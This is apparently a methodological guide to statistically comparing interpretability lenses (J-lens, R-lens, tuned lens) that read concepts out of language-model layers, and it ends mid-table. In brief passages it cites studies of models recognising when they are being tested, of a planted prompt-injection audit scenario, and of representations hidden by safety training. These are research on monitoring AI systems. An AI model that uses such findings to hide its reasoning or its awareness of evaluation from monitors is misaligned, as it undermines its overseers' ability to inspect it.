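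When comparing lenses, the tester should choose one k in advance for the main claim, then publish pass@k for every k up to K, with the shuffled-target curves on the same plot. If one lens is ahead at every k and the shuffled curves are close together, the choice of threshold can't explain its lead. If the curves cross, as they do for lens A and lens B, the tester has to state the values of k at which the claim holds. A crossing may also be noise. In Gurnee and colleagues' 50-concept multihop set, one concept moves the curve by two percentage points.

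The most useful thing to publish is each lens's best rank for every concept, along with K, the accepted words, and the layers and positions searched. Readers can then apply a different cutoff or compute the harmonic mean without rerunning the model.

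## Measuring whether a concept appears earlier

An any-layer pass@k score ignores depth, so it can't show that one lens finds concepts earlier than another. Two lenses can score about the same even when one does. Neel Nanda makes this point about a J-lens fitted only on a vector's effect at its own position. On Anthropic's prompt sets, this version scored only slightly better than the logit lens, although its developers found its readouts better in the late middle layers. Nanda thinks the concepts are probably still present in the late layers, where the logit lens works well and can also detect them.

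Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar pattern for the standard J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between about layers 38 and 58, the J-lens begins to find intermediate concepts while the logit lens mostly doesn't. From about layer 62, the logit lens finds useful ones too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that J-lens readouts are most informative at about 38 to 92 percent of this model's depth, so the layer numbers appear to be percentages of depth.

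A claim that one lens detects a concept earlier than another should also name the concept. On Gurnee and colleagues' planet question, both lenses showed "Mars" and "red" as their top tokens over the same upper layers. The J-lens's early lead came from showing "color", the type of answer. On an arithmetic prompt, both lenses showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers before those. In these two examples, the J-lens revealed the kind of task earlier, but there is little sign that it revealed the intermediate result earlier.

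### The onset layer

The *onset layer* of a concept is the first layer at which it counts as detected. The tester has to choose a threshold k, and can add a persistence rule that requires hits at p tested layers in a row:

onset(k, p) = first layer where the rank is k or better, there and at the next p − 1 tested layers

With p = 1, a single hit is enough. Here are invented ranks of "Mars" for another pair of lenses, tested at every fourth layer.

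| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A | 900 | 8 | 400 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Lens B | 700 | 300 | 40 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

The same ranks support three different conclusions about which lens is earlier.

| Rule | Onset with lens A | Onset with lens B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, one hit | 8 | 20 | A is 12 layers earlier |
| k = 10, two hits in a row | 20 | 20 | tie |
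| k = 50, one hit | 8 | 12 | A is 4 layers earlier |
| k = 50, two hits in a row | 20 | 12 | B is 8 layers earlier |

Lens A's lead depends entirely on its hit at layer 8, after which Mars drops to rank 400. Lens B improves at every step, but the measure reflects this only if the threshold is loose enough.

A persistence rule is useful mainly because chance hits can make a lens seem to detect a concept earlier than it does. Suppose a lens has an independent 5 percent chance of a false hit at each layer. The chance of at least one false hit in the first ten layers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, but the chance of false hits at two consecutive layers among those ten is only about 2 percent. The real benefit is smaller because readouts at neighboring layers resemble each other. A tester can measure it by computing onset layers for the shuffled targets too.

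Ranks can also move up and down between layers near the threshold. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* refitted the J-lens on more text and found that the median rank of the model's top token was 1,756, then 2,035, then 457 at three successive layers.

The rule shouldn't require a concept to stay in the readout until the end, because "Mars" should give way to "red". Even a short persistence rule can remove a concept that the model represents only briefly. Requiring a concept to persist for two or three layers seems a reasonable compromise, but the tester should state the spacing between tested layers. Two hits in a row show the concept at both ends of a five-layer stretch if the tester reads every fourth layer, but cover only two layers if the tester reads every layer. Wider spacing also makes it harder to tell exactly where a concept appears. Nanda notes that because Gurnee and colleagues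 tested only some of the layers, the steps of an arithmetic problem may be less sharply separated than their plot suggests.

### Concepts with no onset

Some concepts never reach the threshold, so they have no onset layer. Leaving them out of an average can make the better lens look worse. Suppose an old lens detects ten easy concepts, all at layer 20. A new lens detects the same ten at layer 16, plus ten harder ones at layer 30. The new lens detects every shared concept earlier, but its average onset is layer 23, compared with layer 20 for the old lens.

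One solution is to compare onsets only for concepts that both lenses find, and to report how many concepts this leaves out. Another is to plot the share of all concepts whose onset is at or before each layer. Concepts that a lens never finds keep its curve below 100 percent, and the tester doesn't need to invent an onset for them.

Layer-by-layer pass@k is a simpler measure:

pass@k at layer l = (number of concepts with rank ≤ k at layer l) / (number of concepts)

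This curve can fall, since a concept may leave the top k after entering it. The curve shows where in the model each lens works, but averaging it over all layers discards that information. A lens that shows Mars from layer 10 to layer 20 gets the same average as one that shows it from layer 30 to layer 40. The average also counts a stray hit as much as any other. At k = 10, lens A has hits at three of the six layers and lens B at two, so lens A has the higher average. Averaging over only the first half of the layers better reflects how early a concept appears, but still doesn't show how many layers earlier it appears.

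### The R-lens results

The developers of the R-lens compared it with the J-lens on their five prompt sets, averaging pass@10 over all layers and separately over the first half of them. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for eight models, fitted on the same texts.

| Model | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 32 |
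| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 62 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 35 billion, 3 billion active | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (mixture of experts) | 122 billion, 10 billion active | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (mixture of experts) | 284 billion, 13 billion active | 43 |

The R-lens did better than the J-lens, both in the first half of the layers and overall, on every model except the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, where it had no advantage. The advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ablating the R-lens's directions also generally reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens's.

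The R-lens's advantage grows with model size, but the reason is unclear. The number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash has only 43, about two thirds as many as the 27-billion-parameter models. Depth might still matter, since the R-lens is supposed to reduce errors that build up from layer to layer. Larger models may form intermediate concepts earlier, so a lens that works better in early layers would have more to detect. They also answer more of the test questions, so the filtered prompts may differ from model to model.

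DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also one of the two models with a specially tuned R-lens, and the tuning could have inflated the R-lens's lead on it. The other is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the smallest mixture-of-experts model on the list. If that is the model where the R-lens had no advantage, the tuning was not enough to produce a lead there.

The developers also give individual examples, some of them striking.

| Text | Position | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
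|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" | "sushi" | Japan | appears at layer 2 | appears at layer 14 |
| "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | "Jordan" | basketball | appears at layer 4 | appears at layer 20 |
| a text containing "Verona" | "Verona" | Italy | first around layer 5 | below rank 1,000 |
| a text that briefly mentions Albert Einstein | not specified | physicists | top ten around layers 6 to 17 | not in the top ten |

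The 12-layer gap in the first example would be 19 percent of the depth of a 64-layer model but 38 percent of a 32-layer one, so it helps to give onsets as a share of depth when comparing models. Although the last two examples are exceptions, a concept that the R-lens shows early usually appears in later J-lens readouts too, according to the developers. They therefore recommend the R-lens mainly for following a computation through the layers, and less for finding out whether a concept is present at all. A score that counts detection at any layer would miss most of the R-lens's benefit.

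The averages are better evidence than the examples, which the developers chose to illustrate the difference. Together, the averages and examples are good evidence that the R-lens shows more relevant words in early layers on all but the smallest models. Shuffled-target curves for each layer would show how much of the R-lens's advantage comes from accidental hits.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens surfaces intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They present this as an early result, to be treated like a colleague's informal update. A more reliable lens doesn't necessarily show an earlier onset. The J++ lens's token filter could make onsets earlier by itself. If Mars has rank 15 and the filter removes eight junk tokens above it, Mars moves up to rank 7 and counts as a top-ten hit, although the map from the vector to the scores hasn't changed. To find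 out how much the new map contributes, a tester could apply the same filter to all three lenses and compare their onsets.

### Linear probes as a reference

A lens should not show that a model has identified Mars before the model has done so, so it helps to know the earliest layer at which a lens could succeed. The R-lens's developers estimated this layer by training a linear probe for each category of concepts to distinguish ten examples, such as ten famous athletes. They found the first layer at which the probe's accuracy reached 99 to 100 percent on a simple question like the one about Michael Jordan. The R-lens's readouts appeared considerably closer to this layer than the J-lens's did.

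The developers call the probe's layer a crude "upper bound" on how early a lens can succeed and say they don't take it too seriously. For landmarks, the R-lens detected the concept before the probe reached the required accuracy, so the probe's layer is a reference point, not a strict limit.

A lens can detect a concept at an earlier layer than a probe partly because the probe has to meet a stricter standard. A probe that is right 95 percent of the time at layer 3 still falls short of its threshold there, while a lens only has to rank the concept in its top ten.

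The comparison is fairer if both methods do the same task. The tester uses the lens to rank only the ten concept words, counts how often the right one comes first, and compares that rate with the probe's accuracy at the same layer on held-out prompts. With the normalization these models use, each token's score is a linear function of the vector, apart from a scaling factor that all tokens share, so choosing the highest of the ten scores is a form of linear classification. The best possible linear probe for those ten concepts must therefore be at least as accurate as any of these lenses on the same prompts. If the lens still does better than the trained probe, the probe probably had too little training data.

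A probe can also succeed before the model has computed the concept. Ten athletes have ten different names, so a probe applied at the name might distinguish them from the tokens alone, before the model has retrieved any facts about them. We then couldn't use the probe's success to determine when "basketball" becomes available. It would be better to train the probe to recognize sports from some athletes and test it on others, because it could then succeed only by finding something that basketball players have in common.

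### Associations already present in the token

Gurnee and colleagues note that the residual stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. But a trained model's vector for a word also reflects which words it tends to appear with. The vector for "sushi" may point partly toward "Japan" before any layer has changed it, and a lens that shows "Japan" at layer 2 may be picking up this association.

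The position makes this explanation more plausible. At "sushi", the model has read "The capital of the country where sushi" but not "originated". If the sentence continued "is most expensive", the answer might be a different capital. So "Japan" can't be the result of working out the full clue here, at layer 2 or at layer 14. The model may still retrieve it early and use it later.

Some of the R-lens's other early readouts are words closely related to the current token. After "fourth" it shows "fifth", and after "color" it shows a Chinese word meaning "of color". These words are easier to interpret than the J-lens's junk tokens, but they are not signs of inference.

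Association is a weaker explanation for "basketball" at layer 4. "Jordan" is also a country and a common name, so the model has to combine it with "Michael". In Nanda's account, the model first combines the two names at "Jordan", then uses the result to look up facts about the player, which could plausibly happen within a few layers. However, "Jordan" may suggest basketball without a first name, especially after the word "athlete".

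To test for an association, the tester can apply the lens to the same word in a text that doesn't call for the concept. For example, the tester could use "She ordered sushi for lunch" to test Japan and "The author Robert Jordan wrote" to test basketball. If "Japan" has the same onset in both sushi sentences, the early hit isn't evidence that the model is answering the question. It could still be evidence of a better lens, since the R-lens would show an association at layer 2 that the J-lens doesn't show until layer 14.

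A stricter control uses clues in which no single word identifies the concept, such as the two planet prompts, with "fourth" for Mars and "third" for Earth. The tester can define a paired onset as the first layer at which "Mars" outranks "Earth" on the first prompt and "Earth" outranks "Mars" on the second. A lens that responds only to "planet" will put the two words in the same order on both prompts, so it can't pass, however early it shows them.

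### Early guesses at the answer

The tuned lens can seem to detect a concept early because it predicts the output. Gurnee and colleagues think it uses early layers to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then shows the most likely token of that kind at every layer. The answer to the planet question will be a color, and "red" is an easy guess. On a protein sequence, the tuned lens showed the next letter, and on both a poem and a face drawn in text characters, it showed whitespace.

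If a tester used "red" as the target, the tuned lens might therefore show an early onset without detecting anything specific to Mars. To control for this, the tester can change the answer but keep its type, for example by asking for the color of the third planet instead of the fourth. Suppose the tuned lens ranks "red" first at layer 15 for both planets, then switches to "blue" for the third at layer 30. Its onset for information about the actual answer is then layer 30. The tester can also check the order in which concepts appear. If "red" appears long before "Mars" in any lens, either the lens is producing a likely color by default or the model has a shortcut that bypasses Mars.

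*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports an early onset that may be partly of this kind. Oskin trained a 12-layer model whose components are designed to be easier to interpret than usual. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model continues with "worst". Oskin decoded what each layer's attention and feed-forward components add to the residual stream, and listed the top five tokens. With the logit lens, relevant words appeared only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, they appeared from layer 3, six layers earlier.

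The hit at layer 3 is "worst", in fifth place, which is the answer the tuned lens learns to predict. "Worst" is then missing from the tuned lens's top five in layers 4 to 8 and returns at layer 9, where the logit lens shows it too. If we require a hit in two consecutive layers, the tuned lens's onset moves to layer 9 and its six-layer lead disappears. That rule is strict here because Oskin decoded each layer's contribution separately, and a later layer need not add "worst" again if an earlier one already has.

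The tuned lens's top token for the feed-forward component at layer 5 was "opposite". This is more interesting because the word describes how the prompt and the answer are related but appears in neither. However, the result comes from a single, very famous prompt, which the model may have memorized.

Oskin also used the logit lens only at the end of the prompt, but used the tuned lens wherever each component's output looked most relevant. For the attention component at layer 5, this was the first "of", where the tuned lens showed "ever", "imaginable" and "possible". A fair comparison would use the same positions for both lenses and add a less familiar sentence, such as "It was the hottest of days, it was the". If the tuned lens had detected an operation that finds opposites, "opposite" should appear again at about layer 5, and "coldest" should replace "worst".

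## Repeating the test across prompts and models

Oskin's result comes from one famous sentence. The Mars prompts have a similar weakness because nearly all of them use the same phrasing. A lens might do well on them only because of that phrasing or a quirk of one model. To check, the tester changes one feature at a time and runs both lenses again.

| What changes | New version of the Mars prompt | What it tests |
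|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "seen from space, the planet fourth from the Sun looks" | whether the result depends on the exact wording |
| Entity | "the color of the planet third from the Sun is" | whether the lens favors one concept |
| Word order | "the color of the fourth planet from the Sun is" | whether it matters where the clue comes |
| Language | "el color del cuarto planeta desde el Sol es" | whether the result holds outside English |
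| Chat format | the same question as a user's message to an assistant | whether the result carries over to ordinary use |
| Readout position | the original prompt, read at "Sun" | whether the result depends on one token |

This takes seven tests, including the original. Testing every combination would take 64.

Some prompt changes also move the position where a lens could detect the concept. In the original prompt, the vector at "planet" can't reflect the word "fourth", but in the reordered prompt it can. The tester should define the readout position by its role, such as the last word of the clue, rather than by its number. A chat format adds a header that opens the model's reply, and this header may be the best place to read. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the J-lens predicted the model's marker best at this header, but even there its AUC ranged from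 0.821 on one benchmark to 0.516 on another, which is close to chance.

The model may also get the reworded question wrong. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, varied the paraphrase, format, context and language of 4,411 factual and mathematical questions and ran the resulting 76,766 prompts on 16 open models. They multiplied each vector by the J-lens matrix and measured how far it moved when the prompt changed. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered the original question correctly, it answered 83.8 percent of the new versions correctly if its vectors were stable and 66.3 percent if they were not. The tester therefore has to check the model's answer to every version.

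More than 93 percent of the movement (measured as squared distance) was common to all questions changed in the same way. A new language or format might therefore lower the rank of every concept together, even if the vectors still distinguish one concept from another. Running the shuffled-target control separately for each version would help reveal this.

### Several wordings for each concept

A single success rate over all prompts can hide how much a lens's results depend on wording. These invented results are for a test with five differently worded prompts for each of 20 concepts.

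| | Lens A | Lens B |
|---|---|---|
| Detections over all prompts | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Concepts detected with at least one wording | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Concepts detected with all five wordings | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Lens A is reliable for twelve concepts and useless for the other eight. Lens B can detect any of the concepts, but only with some wordings, so it suits someone who can reword the same question several times. The number of concepts a lens detects with every wording is worth reporting, along with the number of wordings. If a lens has an independent 90 percent chance of detecting a concept with each wording, it will detect, on average, only about 59 percent of concepts with all of five wordings.

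Using every wording with every concept also makes the wordings easy to compare. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* presents each of 25 facts in five ways, all of which introduce the same falsehood about that fact. Minerva-7B accepted the falsehood on 18 facts when the question assumed it, but on only one to four when the prompt stated it and followed it with a request for the truth. These are the model's answers, not lens readouts, but they show how much the choice of a single wording could affect a test.

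### Telling a model what to think about

In the copying experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, naming a concept was often enough to make it rank first. The experiments also show how much the wording of an instruction matters. They test directed modulation, which means changing what a lens shows by telling the model what to hold in mind. In one trial, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers.

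The researchers used five to eight phrasings for each kind of instruction and counted a hit if the target ranked first at any layer and position. The results below are for two tasks, thinking of a member of a category and working out a mathematical expression.

| Prompt | Example | How often the target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | only the copying task | almost never |
| Bare mention | names the target without an instruction | on most trials |
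| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | slightly more often than with a mention |
| Prohibition | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | about as often as with a mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | well below a mention, but above zero |

Without comparing against the bare mention, a tester would probably conclude that models put concepts into the readout on request. Whether models seem able to keep a concept out also depends on the phrasing. The results with "ignore" suggest that they partly can, but those with the prohibition suggest otherwise.

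In a third task, the model had to count the characters in a line silently. Here the result varied even with the wording of the focus instruction. On Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 percent of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the wording. Some wordings may have been unclear, since they ranged from a direct request to count the characters to a vaguer one to figure out the column number.

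The pattern doesn't seem to be specific to the J-lens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar, earlier experiments. All the models represented a word more strongly than at baseline when told to think about it, and most also did so when told not to. The researchers tried other wordings too, including promises of a reward for thinking about the word.

When a lens stops detecting a concept under a new wording, the cause could be the model or the lens. Running both lenses on every wording helps distinguish these cases. If both stop detecting Mars after the same change, the model has probably stopped representing it in a readable form. If only one does, that lens is probably sensitive to the wording.

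### How much evidence is a 16-point lead?

Suppose two lenses have these results on the same 50 prompts.

| | Lens B detects the concept | Lens B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens A detects the concept | 20 | 12 |
| Lens A misses it | 4 | 14 |

Lens A detects 32 concepts (64 percent) and lens B 24 (48 percent), a lead of 16 points. The 34 prompts on which they agree give no information about which is better, so the test uses only the 16 on which they differ. If the lenses were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. The chance that lens A would win at least 12 of 16 tosses is

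[C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ = 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.038

where C(16,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 prompts out of 16. Lens B could equally have had the lead, so we double this to get p ≈ 0.077. This is the exact McNemar test. Equally good lenses would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 13 tests, so the lead misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

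If one of lens B's four wins had gone to lens A, p would have been 0.021 and the verdict would have changed. With 100 prompts and the same proportions, the split would have been 24 to 8 and p would have been 0.007.

An interval for the size of the lead is more informative than the p-value alone. With b wins for lens A, c wins for lens B and n prompts, the standard error of the lead is approximately

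√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This is 7.7 points here, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 31 points. The formula is only approximate with so few disagreements, so the interval just excludes zero even though the exact test is not significant at the 0.05 level. The true lead could be negligible or very large.

### Prompts made from one template

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. But testers often write a template, such as "the color of the planet ___ from the Sun is", and fill it in with different entities. Suppose the 50 prompts came from five templates with ten prompts each. If lens A happens to favor the names of planets, it could win on all ten prompts from this template for the same reason.

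| Template | Only lens A detects | Only lens B detects |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | 9 | 0 |
| Capitals | 1 | 1 |
| Currencies | 1 | 1 |
| Languages | 1 | 1 |
| Composers | 0 | 1 |

The totals are still 12 and 4, but lens A's whole lead comes from the prompts about planets. On the other 40 prompts, lens B is ahead by one.

To account for this, the tester resamples whole templates. They draw five templates at random, allowing repeats, keep all ten prompts from each, and compute the lead. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the leads as the interval. The planets template is missing from (4/5)⁵, or about 33 percent, of these samples, and lens A never leads in those. The interval now runs from −6 to 54 points.

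Five templates are also too few for a convincing test. If each template counts as one coin toss, even a lens that wins on all five gets a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, no matter how many prompts each template has. With ten templates, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002. A tester who plans to use 50 prompts would do better to write 25 templates with two prompts each than five with ten each.

Prompts can also be related because they share a concept. *Silent Dissent* reads an unspoken country, city or university from models that have given in to a majority. On Qwen3.5-4B, its main score was 0.85, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.92 based on 54 cases. Those cases involved only 18 concepts, and resampling by concept widened the interval to 0.67 to 0.92, which did not change the conclusion.

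*DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous representations that safety training hides, uses 800 prompts, 100 for each of eight subjects. It computes intervals by resampling prompts within each subject 5,000 times, and it compares lenses on the same prompts. Every draw contains all eight subjects, so the intervals show how results might vary with new prompts on those subjects, not with new subjects. They also leave out variation between training runs, because the study used one run for each model size.

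### Many layers, thresholds and positions

Comparing two lenses at 25 layers, four values of k and five positions takes 500 tests. Even if the lenses are equally good, an average of up to 25 tests would show one ahead with p below 0.05. These false leads would tend to occur at neighboring layers, so they could look like a meaningful range of layers.

The simplest solution is to use the tuning prompts to choose one layer range, one k and one position, and to treat everything else as exploratory. If there are several main comparisons, the tester can use the Holm correction. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. For p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the 0.01 result is significant, because 0.03 is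 above its limit and the procedure stops there. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* applied this correction to J-lens scores in 12 categories of risky prompts, and two categories remained significant.

The Holm correction is very strict for 500 overlapping comparisons, so a permutation test suits them better. The tester flips a coin for each template to decide whether to swap the two lenses' results. After going through all the templates, the tester recomputes the 500 leads and records the largest. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the best lead tends to be when the lenses don't differ. The best lead in the real data should exceed 95 percent of the recorded leads.

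### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia describe their replication in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. They fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 texts of 128 tokens each. For comparison, they used the logit lens and also tracked the Chinese word for the concept and the answer.

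| Prompt set | Outcome on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | replicated |
| Typo | replicated |
| Association | low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Multihop | weak effect, and the answer's direction did better in interventions |
| Poetry | did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | did not replicate |

Nanda counts association as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage, and related words ranked much higher than others when the team read the lists. This is plausible, but the team made that judgment after seeing the readouts. If they had fixed a longer list of accepted words in advance, they could have decided the question from the scores. The team also had "moderate success" with directed modulation. Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, but of the six prompt sets, only the multilingual and typo prompts clearly support them, and these require little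 reasoning from one fact to another.

On the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the J-lens was ahead on all six sets, but *The Jacobian lens* reports that the lead varied greatly with depth. The J-lens ranked only 16 percent of the concepts higher than the logit lens did in early layers, and about 60 percent at its best layer. On GPT-2, the J-lens did worse at predicting the next token, so the results on small models are mixed, though they come from different tests.

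The most careful comparison across models is *Silent Dissent*, which preregistered its tests. A model answers a two-step question, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted participants then all give the same wrong answer. If the model switches to their answer, *Silent Dissent* checks whether the lens still shows the original unspoken concept, here Spain. The score is the share of readouts with this concept in the top 100, minus the same share for an unrelated control concept.

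| Model | Layers read | J-lens | Logit lens | Better lens without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.06 | J-lens |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.00 | no difference |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.05 | logit lens, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 0.03 | 0.00 | J-lens |

At k = 100, the J-lens led on all four models, though by a negligible amount on Llama. It led on only two models in the last column, which compares the concept's rank directly with the control's. On Gemma, the logit lens also ranked the right concept above the control, but mostly outside the top 100. The J-lens is therefore more useful on Gemma for reading the top 100 tokens, but the result doesn't show that the logit lens fails to detect the concept.

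The choice of layers mattered too. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers chose layers where the J-lens already had an advantage on a separate set of development questions, so the test could show only that this advantage persisted. At layer 62 of Qwen3.6-27B, which an earlier rule had selected, the J-lens led by 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Gemma is a fairer test because the researchers chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and had predicted that the J-lens would not lead.

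In a further test, the researchers hid the model's earlier answer from the prompt. On questions where the model gave in both times, this lowered the J-lens score by 0.44 on Qwen3.5-4B but raised it by 0.23 on Llama. A tester who used only the original prompt might have concluded that Llama hardly represents the concept after giving in.

A lens may not transfer between versions of the same model either. Gemma's score fell from 0.24 to 0.105 when the J-lens was fitted to the base model instead of the instruction-tuned model under test.

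Models with a different design may need a different fit. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs text through the same 48 layers four times. A J-lens fitted in the usual way, with the final layer as its target, showed only punctuation in the first three passes. When they used the end of each pass as the target instead, concepts appeared from the second pass onward. So if a standard J-lens fails on a new kind of model, that is weak evidence that the model has no readable concepts. The method also needed changes for models that process images. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found that the same uninformative words ranked near the top for different images, so they subtracted the average vector over a set of reference images before applying the lens. They then found that, in several model families, the question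 affected which concepts were readable.

There is some reason to expect late-layer results to transfer between models better than early-layer ones. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how 23 language models from five families arrange the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words. Average similarity between families was 0.78 in late layers, 0.50 at the first layer and 0.64 for the unembedding matrices alone, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score about 0 and matching ones score 1. Similar arrangements don't guarantee that a lens will find the same concepts, but the low early score is a reason to test claims about earlier detection on several model families. The R-lens's early-layer advantage, for example, varied with model size.

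## Scoring readouts by hand with a rubric

A program can search thousands of readouts for "Mars" because Mars has one short name. This works less well when a concept has many names, or when the tester can't say in advance which word should appear. Someone then has to read the words in each readout and judge what they show. People readily find meaning in lists of words, even when there is none, so the tester needs written rules and a way to measure how often raters see a concept that isn't there.

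### Where exact matching fails

In one of Anthropic's safety audits, an auditing program gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about the company disbanding its interpretability team. The model left them out of its reply. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens inside the invented results and found "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud", "poison" and the Chinese character for "fake". A person reading the list soon sees "prompt injection", which means planting text to manipulate a model. A program searching for that phrase would find nothing, because no single token spells it. Searching for "prompt" alone would produce false hits, since the word also appeared when an ordinary model was about to answer a routine coding request.

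Word fragments cause similar trouble. For an experiment on whether a model recognizes a test, Gurnee and colleagues listed 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation. Nine of them are fragments, such as "hypoth" and "simul". The list also includes "bench", which could be the start of "benchmark" or the word for a seat.

Some prompts have no single target word. In one, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. Before the end of the user's sentence, the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum". The difference is easy to see, but "toxic" or "overdose" would have indicated danger just as well.

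A longer list of accepted words helps, but it also produces more chance hits. For large jobs, word lists may be the only practical option. Gurnee and colleagues scored about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts by averaging the log probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* adds up the probabilities of all the words in a list. Neither score shows why a word appears. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "fictional" might appear because the conversation is about novels. Labeling a sample of the readouts by hand would show how often the list is right.

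### A rubric with seven labels

The rubric below gives each token in a readout one label. The examples are for the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is".

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names the concept | the concept's name, with any spacing or capitalization | "Mars", "mars" |
| Near-synonym or translation | another word that points to this concept and not to its rivals | "Marte" (Spanish), "Martian" |
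| Related | a word connected with the concept that would fit a rival as well | "orbit", "Jupiter" |
| Repeats the prompt | a word from the prompt, or another form of it | "planets", "Sun" |
| Predicts the output | the answer, or another plausible next word | "red", "reddish" |
| Unrelated | a readable word with no connection the rater can state in one short sentence | "invoice" |
| Unreadable | punctuation, symbols or a fragment that suggests no particular word | "zinho", "****" |

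Some tokens fit two labels. "Red" is related to Mars, but it is also the model's answer, so a lens that only predicts the next token would show it too. The rubric should therefore have raters check whether a token appears in the prompt or the output before they consider the label "related", so that "red" never counts as evidence that the lens detected Mars.

The one-sentence rule for "unrelated" exists because a long enough chain of associations can connect any two words. An invoice might be for a telescope, and telescopes show planets, but a rater who needs a chain like this to connect two words should choose "unrelated".

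It is reasonable to count a fragment as naming the concept only if the tester listed it beforehand, as with "phot" for photosynthesis. For a two-word name, both words have to appear in the same readout, so "prompt" at one layer and "injection" at another would not count. The two-word rule is strict and will miss some real cases. Even when both words appear in the same readout, that doesn't show that the model connects them. Gurnee and colleagues make this point about a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight", which shows that the three concepts are present but not how the model relates them.

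The tester then combines the labels into a score for the whole readout. The simplest way is to count a readout as a hit if any of its top ten tokens has one of the first two labels, and to report "related" separately. On open-ended prompts, where "danger", "unsafe" and "toxic" are all good answers, the tester can describe the concept in a sentence, such as "the dose is dangerous", and have raters use the same labels to judge tokens against that sentence.

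### Labeling without knowing the lens

The tester should write the rubric before looking at any test readouts. Gurnee and colleagues chose their 28 tokens from words they had already seen in the J-lens's top 20 on six test scenarios. This made sense because they wanted to remove those tokens' directions from the model and see what changed. If they had used the list to measure how often the J-lens detects a test on the same six scenarios, the rate would have been too high.

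A pilot shows where the rules are unclear. Two raters label perhaps 30 readouts from the tuning prompts, compare their labels, and add a rule for each kind of disagreement. The rubric then stays fixed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) followed a similar plan when it had seven language models classify 186 claims. All seven received the same written codebook and worked examples, and before seeing the data, the researchers set the level of agreement they would accept.

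During the real labeling, raters see the items in random order. Each item shows the prompt, the model's answer and the readout, but not the name of the lens or the layer. Raters may still guess the lens, because an early-layer readout full of fragments looks like the J-lens's output rather than the R-lens's. The tester can ask them to write down a guess for each item. If most guesses are right, the raters are not blind, and their expectations could explain a small lead for the new lens.

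Any cleaning of the readouts has to be the same for every lens. Gurnee and colleagues took the top 20 tokens for one illustration and then dropped strings that wouldn't display. That is harmless in a figure, but in a comparison it would remove the tokens that should be scored as "unreadable".

The most important control is to mix in decoys, which pair a prompt with the readout from an unrelated prompt. The raters don't know which items are decoys. Here is an invented result for 50 real readouts and 50 decoys.

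| Rule for a hit | Real readouts | Decoys | Estimated share truly detected |
|---|---|---|---|
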